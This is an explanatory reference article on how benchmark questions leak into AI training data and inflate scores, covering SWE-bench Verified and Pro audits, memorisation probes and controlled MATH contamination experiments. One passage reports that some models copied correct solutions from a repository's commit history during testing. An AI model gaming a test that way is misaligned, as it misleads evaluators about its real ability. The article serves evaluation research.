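# Keeping AI test questions independent of training data

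## What it means for a test to be independent of training

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI model behaves. Most evaluations use a question suite, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Researchers usually call this a benchmark. Some suites test ability, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Others test conduct, such as whether a model deceives the people it works for. Either way, evaluators mainly want to know how the model will behave on questions and in situations that nobody trained it for, rather than on the particular questions in the suite.

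An evaluation is independent if its questions had no influence on how the developers trained or chose the model. This condition is hard to meet because developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, where test questions also appear, and they look at test scores throughout development.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of setting them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of a family of open models in unusual detail.

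Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in passages of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, including text written by other models. Test questions enter at this stage mostly by accident. The team lists three sources: web pages that quote the questions, synthetic training text built from test problems, and public datasets that include the test portion of a suite.

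Later stages shape the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good responses, many of them answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires many tasks with checkable answers, the same kind of task that makes up a question suite. For another open model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran the model's code against test cases.

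A record-keeping error can put test questions into the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a suite of logic puzzles on which the Olmo developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the error.

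Developers also test models before training ends. The *Apertus 1.5* developers continuously scored their model on samples of 100 questions from standard suites during reinforcement learning, and the *K2-Horizon* team used evaluation results to decide on later data and training.

### What a score estimates

A test suite is drawn from a question distribution, which is the population of possible questions and their probabilities. For school algebra, this could be every problem a tester might set, with common types more likely to come up than rare ones. The model has an average accuracy, *p*, over the whole population, but there are too many questions to measure it directly. The tester therefore draws *n* questions, marks the model's answers and reports the fraction that are right.

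As in an opinion poll, if the tester picks the questions at random, the reported fraction equals the true accuracy *p* on average, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* questions. If *p* is 60% and *n* is 500, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Real suites are rarely random samples. The people who build them write or collect what questions they can, and the distribution is whatever questions the same method would produce if they continued.

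The estimate also requires that the sample had no effect on what it measures. If a pollster publishes the names of the 500 respondents and a campaign then visits all of them, the poll no longer describes the electorate, even if the pollster drew the names carefully.

The traditional safeguard in machine learning is to divide the data, train on one part and test on the other. The test part is called a held-out set because developers keep its questions out of training so that they can use them for evaluation. Yarin Gal's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, from the University of Oxford, describes this split as perhaps the most important rule in the field. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the history of benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that researchers put test questions on the internet for anyone to download, even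 though statistical theory called for keeping them locked away. This matters more when the training data is the internet than it did when researchers picked the dataset for each model.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a test was independent of training. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reviewed reporting practices for 30 models and found that most had no public figures on how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Third parties could not compute the figures themselves because they had no access to the training data.

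### Four ways the assumption fails

The questions in a suite can influence a model by four routes:

- The model trained on the same question. A web page quotes a competition problem with its solution, and the page goes into the pretraining data.
- The model trained on a reworded or translated version. A French worksheet sets the same problem.
- The model trained on many questions of the same kind. A developer fine-tunes it on 100,000 multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam.
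- The developers selected models or methods on the test's scores. A team trains ten versions and releases the one that did best.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers, copied or reworded, in a model's training data, though usage varies. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) starts with a formal definition in which contamination occurs when the training and test sets share at least one member. Taken literally, this definition covers copies but not translations. Yet the survey reports that training on translated test sets raises scores on the English originals and escapes existing detection methods.

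Copies of test questions are the easiest to find. *K2-Horizon* searched its training data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in test questions, extended each match, and deleted the documents that matched closely. This removed 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. These documents made up at most 0.026% of any dataset, but even so small a share can expose much of a test suite. MMLU, a suite of multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects, has 14,042 questions and accounted for 117,227 of the matches. Exposure of public questions contributed to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, a suite of coding tasks.

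The same team acknowledges that its search does not find paraphrases or translations. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for these in the Olmo 3 data by having a language model judge whether learning to solve a training item would be enough to solve a test question. One exercise in MBPP, a suite of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same job with different code and variable names. They found at least one such equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter that they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks, since any large body of Python code will include something that flattens a list, but the CodeForces figure is harder to explain this way.

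Choosing models or methods by their test scores leaves no trace in the training data. Questions that developers use this way, but do not train on, form a validation set. Because they have influenced the choice, they no longer make a clean final test. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne, until one colour passes the significance threshold by luck. Similarly, a team that tries enough training methods will find one that happens to suit the questions in its suite. The bias grows with the number of tries, even if the questions stay private, as most of those in the mathematics suite FrontierMath do.

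How much harm this does depends on how hard the developers select. The *K2-Horizon* team chose among three candidate mixtures of training data by their predicted average score on 13 suites, and with only three candidates, luck could have had little effect on the result. The Olmo 3 developers made many more decisions. They used a large collection of tasks to guide development and, as a precaution, set aside four further suites on which they did not run the model before release (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development suites largely carried over to the unseen ones, so in that case selection had not inflated the scores by much.

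Keeping a test out of development decisions does not keep its questions out of training data. The Olmo 3 developers kept four suites out of their decisions, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. But MMLU-Pro is public, and it produced the second-largest number of matches in the K2-Horizon data.

### How far a contaminated score moves

Suppose a suite has 500 questions and 100 of them, or 20%, appeared in the training data. The model answers 95% of those correctly. On questions it has not met before, its accuracy is 60%, and that is its true ability. It gets 95 of the exposed questions right and 240 of the other 400, for a total of 335. The reported score is

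0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67, or 67%.

If *s* is the exposed share, *m* is accuracy on exposed questions and *p* is true ability, the score is *sm* + (1 − *s*)*p*, which exceeds true ability by *s*(*m* − *p*). Here that inflation is 0.2 × 0.35, or 7 percentage points. It is proportional to the exposed share and shrinks as true ability rises, because a stronger model would have answered more of the exposed questions correctly anyway.

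The table gives the inflation in percentage points when the model answers 95% of exposed questions correctly.

| Share of questions exposed | True ability 30% | True ability 60% | True ability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| 50% | 32.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

Seven points is more than three times the standard error of a 500-question suite. Adding questions would reduce random error but not the inflation, as long as the exposed share stays the same. The inflation can also change rankings. A rival with a true ability of 65% and no exposure would score about 65% and rank below the weaker model. Near the top of the scale the inflation is small, but so are the gaps between competing models.

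The formula treats exposure as helping only on the exposed questions, which can greatly understate how much it inflates a score. Spiesberger and colleagues took MuSR, a suite of long reasoning problems set in short stories, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of it, with worked reasoning from a stronger model. Before this training, the model scored 66.0%. Afterwards, it scored 87.9% on the half it had trained on and 87.3% on the other half. An auditor who compared the two halves to look for contamination would have found a gap of only 0.6 points, although the score had risen by more than 20 points.

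### Narrow and broad claims

Whether those 20 points are false depends on what the score is supposed to show. The model did get better at MuSR problems, including ones it had never seen, so it is true that it answers questions from this distribution well. The broader claim that it has become better at reasoning needs evidence from other tests, and here there was little. On a related suite of detective puzzles, the model scored 28.3% before the training and 27.7% after, though both scores were close to guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. Gains can carry over to other tests, as they did with MBPP, where fine-tuning on reworded versions of half the problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate suite of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

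Training on similar questions is often just teaching. A developer who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems should train it on such problems, and a test with new ones then measures that skill fairly. The score is misleading when someone uses it to support a broader claim. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers routinely treat a finite, specific set of tasks as a measure of general ability.

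Researchers disagree about whether such training counts as contamination. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, counts a model as contaminated if it was exposed to the evaluation distribution, even if its developers intended this. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such training is not malpractice and may be unavoidable, but that it distorts comparisons between models. The second view fits the evidence better, though most of that evidence comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues.

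Researchers compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, 56 in all. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the later models led by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a suite of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other suites for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead fell to about half a point on each, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

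Memorised answers probably do not explain the original lead. On two other suites, ARC and HellaSwag, the later models had no significant lead when the test measured the probability each model assigned to each possible answer. They had a large lead when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. If the later models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats. They had more practice at multiple choice and really were better at such exams, but it was a mistake to infer that developers had learned to get more general ability out of the same computation.

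Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to worrying about whether tests are independent of training. If developers can bring every common task into the training data, a model may be useful for nearly everything people ask of it, and its performance on unfamiliar questions matters less. They accept the point and ask developers who rely on it to say so. The argument works best for ability, where the common tasks are known and a failure on a rare one may be tolerable. It works poorly for conduct, because a developer who tests for deception wants to know what the model will do in situations that nobody thought to write down.

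## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: public coding tasks that models had seen

SWE-bench Verified is a suite of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. For about eighteen months after its release in August 2024, leading developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched a model. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the suite, stopped using it because many of the tasks were faulty and models had seen some of the suite's tasks in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

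### How a bug report becomes a test

Open-source programmers share their code on sites such as GitHub, where each project keeps its code in a repository. A user who finds a bug files a report. Somebody writes a fix, usually adds tests that would have caught the bug, and submits both. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the fix into the code.

The original SWE-bench (2023) turned 2,294 such episodes from 12 Python repositories into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the procedure. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code so that two sets of hidden tests pass. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and checks that nothing else has broken.

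This produces realistic tasks with automatic marking, but the programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not other people's. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the report describes code that ignores an option called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning with the exact wording the maintainers had settled on while discussing the fix. A model that sees only the report could hardly guess that wording.

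To remove faulty tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original suite. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original suite and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that widely used repositories with permissive licences are prime candidates for training data. Deleting the test files from that data does not remove the answers, because once maintainers merge a fix, every later copy of the repository contains it, and the release notes may describe it. To keep a model from learning any of the answers, a developer would have to discard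 much of what programmers have written about these projects since then.

### The February 2026 audit

Progress on the suite had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

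The auditors took 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 82 tasks (59.4%) had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct fix did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

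One faulty task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the human fix introduced but the task description does not mention. A model can fix the bug completely and still fail the tests because it gave its function a different name.

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 kept failing them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full suite, and there may be more among the 362 that the auditors did not review. Because the audit focused on tasks that o3 failed, it was also poor at finding tests that accept bad work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing solutions it examined, though the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

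OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a new parameter called "edit_only" that its description does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit memorized information from the other model. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the probed model produced. Where the recall appeared strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

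All three models reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. One task was to stop Django from accepting usernames that ended in a line break. Given only the task's identifier, Gemini described the bug and produced the corrected lines of code with their line numbers. A good programmer could work out the fix from a description of the bug, but not from an identifier.

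### What a remembered answer is worth on a faulty task

A strong model normally gains little from remembering an answer, but on a faulty task, memory can determine whether it passes. If the hidden tests require a function name that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the human fix will use that name and pass, while an equally able model without that memory will write a working fix and fail.

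Suppose that 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty and the other 418 are sound, and that two models each solve 380 of the sound tasks but can't solve any faulty ones by skill alone. If one model has also memorized the required details for 41 of the faulty tasks, it scores 421 out of 500, or 84.2%, while the other scores 76%. The 8.2-percentage-point difference is larger than the progress that the best models had made in the previous six months, and none of it reflects ability. If the 41 memorized tasks had been typical sound ones, memorization would have added only about 0.7 points, because the model would have solved about 37 of them without it.

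The problem therefore grows as models improve, because a model that already solves nearly all the sound tasks can raise its score mainly by passing faulty ones. A model that passed every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so if OpenAI's reviewers were right about the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed more than 50 of them. Memorization need not explain all of those passes. A capable model can sometimes guess a function name from the conventions of the surrounding code, and the reviewers had called the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable without having seen the answers. But a score in this range is no longer enough to tell whether a model is better at programming, better at guessing or more familiar with the answers.

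The same reasoning applies to the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, which are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task suite. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them, so the share it solved from memory is unknown.

### The replacement

Deng and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and less exposed. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the average human fix changes 107 lines of code across four files. The tasks come in three parts:

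- 731 public tasks, from open-source repositories.
- 858 held-out tasks, which resemble the public ones but come from other repositories.
- 276 commercial tasks, from private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

For the public and held-out parts, the designers used only repositories with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. This protects the test less than secrecy would, because the code stays online and AI developers decide whether to leave it out of their training data.

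SWE-Bench Pro also addresses the problem of unstated details by giving each task a list of requirements, which human writers based on the hidden tests, and, where necessary, the function names those tests expect. If these additions were complete, remembering the fix would no longer give a model information that other models lacked.

Before recommending Pro in February, OpenAI ran its contamination probe on it. It found some recall, but the cases were significantly rarer and milder than on Verified, and no model produced a complete human fix word for word. Other organisations were switching too, including the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro and announced the change in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

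Five months later OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise may come from how testers ran the models, since the best score in Deng and colleagues' table, for models of autumn 2025, is 43.6%. OpenAI then audited all 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents examined those in detail, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were classed as broken, or 27.4% of the suite. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

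The faults OpenAI named all concern task quality. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Some descriptions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two. Contamination was not among the reasons for the withdrawal. A suite of only secret tasks would have had the same faults if its builders had taken the descriptions and tests from project histories in the same way.

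The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in June for another reason. According to The Decoder, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to the code. Keeping a suite out of the training data does not prevent this, because the answer is available during the test.

Memorisation may still have raised scores on Pro. The engineers judged about a quarter of the tasks to be broken, not counting those whose main fault was a lenient test. A model that failed all of these broken tasks could not have scored much above 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed some of them, from memory, by luck or because the engineers had judged the tasks too harshly. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation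 to GPT-5.5's Pro score when it launched the model in April.

### How much of the score was memory

OpenAI's probe showed that three models had memorized some tasks, but it did not measure how much this raised their scores. The questioning model was given the answers and had 15 turns to extract them, whereas a model taking the test gets no such prompting. OpenAI also did not publish how many tasks showed strong recall.

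Some apparent recall is probably inference or general knowledge. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it. The higher rate for SWE-bench suggests that the models had been exposed to it, but the 53% figure shows how often a model can name the right file without that exposure.

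Press (2026), a co-creator of SWE-bench, objects that models cannot have memorised the answers because scores were near 0% at first. Those low scores are good evidence that training on GitHub was not enough for 2023 models to do well. They are much weaker evidence about later models, from which OpenAI did extract fixes.

A more direct way to estimate the effect is to disguise the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models altered versions of the Verified tasks that kept the same bugs. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. A Django class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite".

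Scores fell for all four models tested. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Rewording the bug reports alone made almost no difference, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The models seem to have depended more on familiarity with the repository than on familiarity with the question.

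Whether the lost points were false depends again on what the score is used to claim. A model's familiarity with Django helps a company that uses Django, but not one whose code the model has never seen.

Chen and colleagues argue that the disguise did not simply make the tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise on 110 tasks created after the model's release. This is limited evidence because the model solved only about 19 of the tasks. A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been 4 or 5 tasks, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

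For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead used an automated auditor, which compared every model's solutions with the human fixes and estimated the probability that each had come from memory. It found signs of memorisation on both Verified and Pro, so Anthropic removed the suspicious tasks and scored the models again. At the auditor's reference setting, which removed 8% to 15% of each suite, Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained. But the auditor checks mainly for copied code and comments, and might miss a model that remembered one required name and wrote the rest itself.

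Memorization therefore probably adds several points to a typical later score on Verified, enough to change the ranking of the leading models. It probably explains only a small part of the rise from 33.2% in 2024 to above 80%. A more reliable estimate would require controlled training runs with and without the test material, as researchers have done for mathematics and science questions.

### OpenAI as judge and competitor

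OpenAI sells coding models, and it benefited when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a different suite in its index. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. The Decoder reports that the change raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76 points and moved it ahead of one of the two leading configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code. A company that sells models has a reason to look harder for faults in a test on which they do badly.

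There are also reasons to believe the findings. Artificial Analysis, which does not sell competing models, abandoned Pro before OpenAI did. Anthropic, a direct rival, confirmed signs of memorisation on both suites. OpenAI's example tasks are public, so anyone can compare the pylint task's description with its tests.

Outsiders cannot easily check the totals. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so nobody else can rescore models on the tasks that passed review. In 2024, OpenAI had released all its reviewers' annotations for SWE-bench. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would require published scores to include the results of any review and a second score on the cleaner tasks. This would take little extra work for a company that has already done the review, and it would largely answer the suspicion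 of self-interest.

### Coding tests in late 2026

No single suite has replaced Verified. In July, OpenAI named no successor and asked for new suites written by experienced software developers. Several now exist, and their builders try to limit exposure by writing original tasks, keeping tasks private, or both. Other builders keep collecting recent tasks.

Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, which has 113 original tasks across 91 repositories and hand-written tests. Nobody ever merged a solution to these tasks, so no later copy of the code contains the answer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also has original tasks, and 76 of its 100 are private. Its builders compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to catch accidental overlap.

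FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. It extends a method in which open-source maintainers write criteria for whether they would accept a change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the suite when it launched GPT-6.2 in November. Cognition also has an interest in the results, since Devin runs on models that the suite ranks, including GPT-6 Astra.

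Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score in September, at 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusual task can move a score by up to ten points. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to inspect. OpenAI could find the faults in Pro's public tasks because Scale AI had published them, but if a private suite has a broken test, its owner may be the only one to notice.

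## MATH and GPQA: test questions copied or reworded into training data

Researchers could only estimate indirectly how much memorization raised the SWE-bench scores. In smaller models, they can measure the effect directly by adding test questions to the training data of some models but not others. They have done this with MATH, a suite of competition problems with worked solutions. GPQA, a suite of graduate-level science questions, became an unplanned case in July 2026, when readers of a published training dataset found reworded GPQA questions in it.

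### Planted copies of the MATH test

In the most tightly controlled experiment, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues pretrained dozens of small models on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test. The models had 34, 62, 93, 153 or 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162, and each contained all 5,000 problems with their solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. The largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy made up about 0.02% of its data and 100 copies about 2%.

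Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test questions solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models, which solved almost none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum.

A single copy had no visible effect on accuracy, but it did lower the model's loss, which measures how much the correct text surprises the model. The loss on a token is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the average loss on the MATH solutions,

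loss = *E* + *C*₀ · *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the computing power spent on pretraining and *E* is the floor that the loss approaches as *C* grows without limit. For clean data the floor was 3.594. Almost every model that had seen even one copy was already below it.

The experiment shows that one copy of the test leaves a measurable trace well before it changes the score. It does not establish that one copy was worth more than infinite computing power, which is what the floor would mean if read literally. The floor is extrapolated from five small models, with one training run for each setting. A loss of 3.594 also means giving the correct token a probability of only about 3%, and a much larger clean model would very probably do better than that by learning mathematics.

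These models had memorised text instead of learning mathematics. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, even for models trained on 316 copies.

### What further training and longer answers did

More fresh text diluted the copies when the researchers trained some models on up to 16 times the standard 20 tokens per parameter. With few copies in the data, the extra text lowered the loss on the MATH solutions, but with many copies it raised the loss because the copies became a smaller share of the training data. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter models and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter ones. Many commercial models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a stray copy early in their training may matter less than the basic experiment suggests, but a copy near the end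 has little fresh text after it.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems, a normal next step for a developer, helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test but raised the test loss of those that had seen more. It still improved the contaminated models' mathematics, lowering their loss on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 settings. Test loss rose in the models that had seen more copies because they forgot the old solutions faster than they learned to handle new problems.

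Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones. A model normally picks each token at random, favouring likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest token. Suppose a model gives the memorised token a probability of 99% at every step. At temperature 1, its chance of reciting 100 tokens without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 400 tokens it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 2%. The largest model behaved much like this after training on 316 copies. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

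A constant 99% is a simplification, because a model becomes surer as it recites. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the token at position *t* is roughly *E* + *A* · *t*^(−α), with *E*, *A* and α now describing a single model. The chance of reciting a whole solution is *e* raised to minus the sum of these losses, which gives three cases:

- If *E* is above zero, every further token costs at least that much, and the chance shrinks exponentially with length.
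- If *E* is about zero and α is at most 1, the sum still grows without limit, but slowly, so the model can recite long passages and eventually fails.
- If *E* is about zero and α is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model has a fixed chance of reciting a solution of any length.

An evaluator could therefore test at temperature 1 to keep models from reciting memorized answers. In the experiment, this cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The drawback is that it also halved the accuracy of models with little or no contamination. It may work less well on a large model that has memorized only the final number and can write plausible steps towards it.

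### LeakScale's estimate of the effect of exposure

The planted copies show what happens to models too small to solve the problems. When a larger model answers correctly, it is hard to tell whether the answer came from ability or memory. In *LeakScale* (September 2026), Singh wrote tasks that nobody can solve by skill, so ability could not explain a correct answer.

Each task has a database query or a short Python program and four values that could go into it. Only one value makes the program pass all the hidden tests, and nothing in the task indicates which. A private table links the task's code to the right value. A model that has not seen the table can only guess, and will be right about 25% of the time.

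Singh then fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Each combination of model and programming language had 1,024 tasks and two adapters. Singh trained Adapter A on the table entries for half of the tasks and Adapter B on the entries for the other half, repeating each entry 32 times in each of two formats. Every task therefore had one adapter trained on its entry and one that was not, so any average difference between the two cannot come from easier tasks. It also cannot come from fine-tuning in general, because both adapters had the same amount.

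Exposure to the entry raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.22 percentage points on database queries and 7.20 on Python, and Gemma's by 10.66 on database queries and 4.26 on Python. All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. This is good evidence that exposure causes higher scores.

The sizes are much less general because they depend on how strongly Singh applied the adapters (at a scale between 0.28 and 0.44) and on the temperature (1.8 for Gemma on database queries and 0.7 in the other three cases). Even after 64 repetitions, the models chose the right value only 28% to 36% of the time, so a model won't necessarily reach the 95% in the worked example at the start of this reference.

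The effect was still 3.21 to 10.31 points on paraphrased tasks and 2.80 to 5.60 points when Singh changed the structure of the database or the program's interface. But every version of a task uses the same link between code and value, which gives the model a fixed cue that a reworded mathematics problem would not contain.

### Qwen2.5 and the unfinished problems

Researchers can check what a released model has memorized even when its training data is secret, as OpenAI did with coding fixes. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off mathematics problems partway through and prompted models to continue them. One problem began "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied the missing half, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

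Test questions often appeared in training data, either copied or reworded. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 test problems from MATH. Given the first 60% of each problem, the specialised maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

The researchers repeated the test on newer problems to check whether Qwen was just good at guessing how a mathematics problem ends. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. On the AIME, an American school competition, it completed 20% of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. This drop between two years of the same competition is hard to explain unless the model had seen some of the 2024 problems in training.

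The finding also helped explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result and found that part of the apparent gain was due to format. The standard chat layout, which the base model had not been trained to use, lowered its scores. Without that layout, the model did about as well before reinforcement learning as after it.

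For the rest, they propose a mechanism. The training method limits how far an update can usefully move a token's probability, in this case to within 20% of its old value. Consider a token with a probability of 0.85:

1. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising.
2. Its lower limit is 0.68, and if the probability falls below that, random rewards push it back up on average.
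3. On balance, then, random rewards make the token likelier.

A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Its probability can reach either limit, so random rewards push it in no particular direction. Memorised solutions consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so random rewards can make a model reproduce them more reliably.

To test whether the gains would hold on unfamiliar questions, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 700 five-step or 700 ten-step problems and tested it on another 300 of the same kind. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. When the researchers inverted the rewards, so that right answers earned the least, performance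 collapsed.

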